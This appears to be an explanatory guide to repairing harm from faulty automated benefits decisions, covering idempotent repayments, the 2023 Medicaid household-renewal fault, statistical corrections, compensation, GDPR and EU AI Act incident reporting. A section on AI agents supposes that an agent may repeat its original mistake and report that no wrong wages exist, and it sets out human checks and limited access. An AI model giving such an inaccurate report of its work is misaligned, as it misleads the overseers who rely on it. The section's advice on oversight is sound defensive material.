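Stopping a faulty pipeline prevents new harm, but the people it already affected are still without their money or health coverage. The agency has to find all of them, including those who never complained, and then correct their records and the decisions made about them without making new mistakes. In 2023, US states had to do this for several hundred thousand people who had lost Medicaid because of errors in renewal systems.

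### The order of work

Suppose a payroll company reports the wages of 1,800 claimants at the hypothetical benefits agency, and in April 2026 it switches from monthly pay to running totals. The first wrong wages are in May's file, which arrives on 3 June, and the group is too small to set off the agency's checks. On 8 June the rule suspends 1,700 of these claimants. The other 100 started their jobs in May, so their totals are correct. On 22 June the call-centre manager notices that many callers disputing their letters have the same payroll company.

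| Step | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Stop | Makes no more suspensions based on this company's wages |
| Preserve the evidence | Saves the original files, the logs, and the agent's version and instructions, and turns off automatic deletion |
| Date the fault | Tests earlier files until it finds the last sound one |
| List what the fault touched | Traces the 1,800 wages to every decision, letter and statistic that used them |
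| Correct the source | Gets a new May file from the payroll company |
| Rerun | Repeats the comparison on a copy, with payments and letters switched off |
| Decide again | Applies the rule to the correct wages and has an official review any that still disagree |
| Tell people | Writes to everyone affected and to every organisation that received the wrong data |
| Compensate | Pays what it owes, plus something for the losses it caused |

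To find when a fault began, staff can test the middle file of a series, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and repeat until they reach the first bad file. With 250 daily files, this takes about eight tests. This method works only if the fault persisted once it began. If the fault was intermittent, staff have to test every file. Here the software changed in April, but the first wrong wage arrived in June, so the list of affected decisions starts in June.

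The list should come from the lineage records rather than from complaints. It should also include the 100 claimants whose wages were right by chance, because June's running totals will be wrong for them too.

The agency could estimate May's pay itself by subtracting April's figure from the total. Those estimates may be good enough for restoring payments, but the agency should flag them as inferred until the payroll company confirms them.

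### How much to stop, and whom to pay first

Stopping suspensions for only the affected group is reasonable once staff know the cause and a program can identify everyone affected. Until then, the agency should hold all new suspensions. On the morning of 22 June, the manager knows only that several callers share a payroll company, and other companies may have made the same change.

Next, the agency must decide whether to restore payments immediately or check each claim first. Suppose the benefit is £100 a week, checking takes two weeks, and 1,650 of the 1,700 suspended claimants declared their wages correctly. Checking first would withhold another £330,000 in total from those 1,650 people. Restoring first would pay about £10,000 to the 50 whose declarations were wrong. On 22 June the agency does not know how many declarations were correct, but it can make a rough estimate in a day or so by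 phoning a random sample of 50 claimants.

Checking before restoring payments makes more sense if the sample shows that most suspensions were right for other reasons. The agency can also run a quick check against a second source before paying, as HMRC did when it used employment records to restore Child Benefit. If the fault created debts, the agency should stop collecting them while it checks, since a short delay rarely does it much harm.

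### Why a second run can pay people twice

The agency owes each of the 1,650 claimants two missed payments, or £200. Suppose a program starts paying them and crashes after the first 1,000. If someone restarts it from the top of the list, those 1,000 people will get £200 twice. The agency will have overpaid £200,000, and may then try to recover it from the same people whose payments it missed. Similarly, a step that deducts £40 for an old debt will deduct £80 if it runs twice.

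A step is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Whether it is idempotent often depends on how its author worded the instruction.

| Instruction | Total after one run | Total after two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Add £200 to what the claimant has received | £200 | £400 |
| Set the arrears for 8 to 21 June to £200 | £200 | £200 |

For payments, the program can calculate the difference each time:

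amount to send = correct entitlement for the period − payments already made or on their way

A claimant entitled to £400 for four weeks who has received £200 gets another £200. If the program runs again, the difference is zero and it pays nothing more. The formula also prevents duplicate payments to people whose claims staff have already restored by hand, as long as staff recorded those payments in the same place. If the result is negative, the program should send the case to an official instead of creating a debt.

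The formula can still fail if two copies of the program run at once, because both may read the old total before either records a payment. Each payment therefore needs a unique key made from the claim number, period and reason, and the payment system should reject any key it has already accepted. The key must not contain the time or run number, because these change with every attempt. Letters need keys as well, or a rerun could send 1,700 people a second suspension notice.

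A rerun can also double a table. If it adds its 200,000 rows to June's results instead of replacing them, the table will hold 400,000 rows when the next step reads it. The rerun should also use the rules and circumstances that applied in the original period, because a claimant's hours may have changed since then. Before releasing any money, staff should run the whole repair twice on a copy and confirm that the second run produces no further payments or letters.

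### Children who lost Medicaid with their parents

During the pandemic, US states kept people enrolled in Medicaid in return for extra federal money. From April 2023 they could again remove people who no longer qualified. Federal rules require a state to look first at data it already has, such as wage records. If the data show that someone is still eligible, the state must renew their coverage without asking for paperwork.

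The state must do this for each person separately, because members of one family can face different income limits. According to Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026), in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, the typical limit is 255% of the federal poverty level for children and 138% for adults in states that expanded the programme. In a family at 200%, the children would qualify but their parents would not.

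Some states' systems tested the whole household instead of each person. When they could not renew everyone automatically, they asked the family for more information and ended cover for every member if nobody replied (Lieb, 2023, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*). The states already had the data they needed to keep the children enrolled. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023), a letter sent to all states on 30 August, explained that states may not demand more information to renew such children.

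Three weeks later, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the fault. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain cover, including people in CHIP, a related programme for children. All 30 had to pause procedural terminations for the people affected unless they had another way to ensure that nobody eligible lost cover because of the fault.

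Many officials had thought their systems were correct. West Virginia's Medicaid commissioner told Lieb that it "was never clear that this was against the rule". *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that Illinois had deliberately programmed its system to review eligibility by household. The software worked as its designers intended, so checking for malfunctions would not have revealed the problem, but testing it with a made-up family that had an ineligible parent and an eligible child would have.

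### How complete the Medicaid repair was

GAO later reported that about 420,000 people lost coverage because of the household fault, fewer than first announced in September. They lived in 28 of the 29 states with the fault; the remaining state fixed its system before anyone was removed. The September figure came from a preliminary assessment, and some states' estimates may have been too high, but neither agency explains the difference.

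CMS officials told GAO that states had reinstated all of these people by January 2024. States had to restore coverage retroactively, which can help with bills from the gap but cannot restore an appointment that a parent cancelled because the child seemed uninsured. People also need to know they are covered again, which is why the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families called for widespread publicity in *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023).

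The count also includes only people who lost coverage after renewals resumed. Some states probably had the household rule before then, so it may also have removed eligible children before the pandemic. GAO gives no figure for those children.

Georgetown's researchers urged states to pause all procedural terminations, partly because their systems might have other problems. Texas, which was not in the September total, did have other problems. CMS found that system errors there had removed about 100,000 eligible people, some of whom had returned renewal forms that the system had not processed. A pause limited to the household fault would not have protected these people. However, a wider pause also keeps ineligible people enrolled. This happened in California because of a defect rather than a pause, which delayed the removal of about 175,000 people who no longer qualified.

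An audit of Ohio shows how many errors can fall outside a targeted repair. *Ohio Generally Completed Medicaid Eligibility Actions During the Unwinding Period*, by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 140 enrollees from April to August 2023 and found nine wrong decisions. It estimated that Ohio had wrongly renewed or ended eligibility for 78,486 of about 1.2 million people, or 6.5%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The audit counted errors of every kind, so it does not measure how well Ohio repaired the household fault.

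Fixing the systems took longer than correcting the enrolments. New York planned to have staff review family members by hand until contractors delivered a permanent fix, and in April 2024 some states still relied on temporary measures. Such measures can cause problems later, so each should have an owner and an end date. Some states added manual overrides in 2020 to keep people enrolled, and GAO found that these later stopped the systems from reviewing some people automatically.

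CMS gave states until 31 December 2026 to comply with all the renewal rules. States with known problems must send CMS an update every six months, with evidence that they are meeting their milestones. GAO's *Medicaid* (2024), the audit's web page, records that by January 2026 CMS had carried out GAO's recommendation to improve oversight. From January 2027, most states must carry out renewals for adults in the expansion group every six months, so the repaired systems will have more renewals to process.

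### What an agent may do in a repair

An AI agent can save days of work by searching logs, suggesting when a fault began, writing the repair program and drafting letters. It should work only on copies of the data. Brooks and colleagues report that some states already use AI to extract information from documents and improve data matching, so similar tools may be available for repairs.

The agent that made the original mistake may make it again. If it mistook running totals for monthly pay in June, it may do the same when asked to list the wrong wages, and report that there are none. A new session or a different model reduces this risk but does not remove it, because models often share errors. The agency should compare the agent's list with one that ordinary code produces from the lineage records, and with the payroll company's list of employees.

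Staff should also collect payslips from about 30 affected claimants and work out the right result for each by hand. The repair should reproduce all of these results before staff run it on the live data.

A person should decide who counts as affected, approve the repair and release the payments. The agent should have read-only access to the preserved evidence and should not be able to close the incident. Staff should save the agent's version and instructions before changing either, because they are part of that evidence.

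### Correcting published figures

Agencies that publish daily or monthly totals can add missing records to the total for the period in which they find them or to the totals for the periods the records belong to. For example, if a health agency loses 100 cases on Tuesday, 150 on Wednesday and 200 on Thursday, and finds them on Friday, it can add all 450 to Friday's total or add each day's missing cases to that day's total.

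| Version | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 500 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 700 |
| Missing cases added on Friday | 500 | 450 | 450 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Missing cases added to their own days | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 700 |

Both corrections give the right total of 3,000, but only the last row shows the steady rise. Adding everything on Friday creates a false surge, as happened on England's dashboard in October 2020. The main chart should therefore show cases on the days they belong to, with a note giving the date and size of the correction.

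The agency should also keep the first version available. It shows what officials knew when they made their decisions, and researchers can use it to measure the fault, as the economists did with England's missing cases.

### Telling people and paying compensation

The letter to a suspended claimant should give the wrong figure and the correct one, the amount the agency owes, the payment date, and a phone number to call if the claimant still disagrees. People should not have to apply for arrears that the agency can calculate itself. Many of Australia's Robodebt repayments came only after a class action.

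Arrears do not cover an overdraft fee or a late-rent charge. If people have to prove such losses, few will get anything, as HMRC's 51 compensation payments suggest. A small fixed payment to everyone affected, with the option of claiming more, would reach people who don't know how to complain. Some of the money would go to people who lost nothing, but checking thousands of small claims can easily cost more than those unnecessary payments.

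Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK law based on it, organisations must take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data without delay. They must also tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, if the benefits agency sent its list of suspensions to local councils, a council may have stopped someone's council tax discount, and correcting the agency's own database would not restore it.

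Some faults are also personal data breaches, which the GDPR defines as breaches of security that lead to harms such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The regulation as adopted in 2016 gives organisations 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A payroll company's switch to running totals is probably not a breach, but an agent overwriting records without permission might be. The agency should therefore ask its data-protection officer on the first day.

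### Reporting a serious AI incident

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the proposed deadlines. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. The provider then has up to 15 days to report it to the authorities, ten days if someone has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

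It is unclear whether 1,700 wrongful suspensions would count. The draft covers indirect harm, such as a loan refused because of a wrong credit score, but it limits the fundamental-rights category to significant interference on a large scale. It also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. If staff gave the agent March's file by mistake, the agency might not have to report the suspensions, even though the claimants would suffer the same harm.

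Under the draft, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Such changes include updating the software involved, editing log files and overwriting training data. This need not delay help for claimants, because the agency can stop suspensions and restore payments without changing the agent.

The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. But the rules that classify benefits systems as high-risk now apply only from December 2027, so the duty will probably have little effect on those systems before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

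An agency should write an incident report whether or not the law requires one. The Commission's draft form, European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised that it was reportable. These dates show how long a fault was silent and how long people took to act on it. For the payroll fault, the report could look like this:

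| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault entered the pipeline | 3 June, in May's wage file |
| First wrong decision | 8 June |
| First sign of trouble | 11 June, when a claimant phoned to dispute a wage |
| Who recognised the fault | The call-centre manager, on 22 June |
| Time silent | 19 days after the file arrived, and 11 days after the first call |
| People affected | 1,700 suspended, of whom 1,650 had declared their wages correctly |
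| Cause | The payroll company switched to running totals without telling the agency |
| Why the checks missed it | They compared the distribution of all wages together, not by payroll company |
| Repair | Payments restored on 24 June; comparison rerun on 2 July with a corrected file |
| Still unknown | Whether smaller payroll companies made the same change |

The entry for who recognised the fault is worth comparing across incidents. If that person is nearly always a claimant or a call handler, the automatic checks are missing the faults that hurt people, even if they catch many others.
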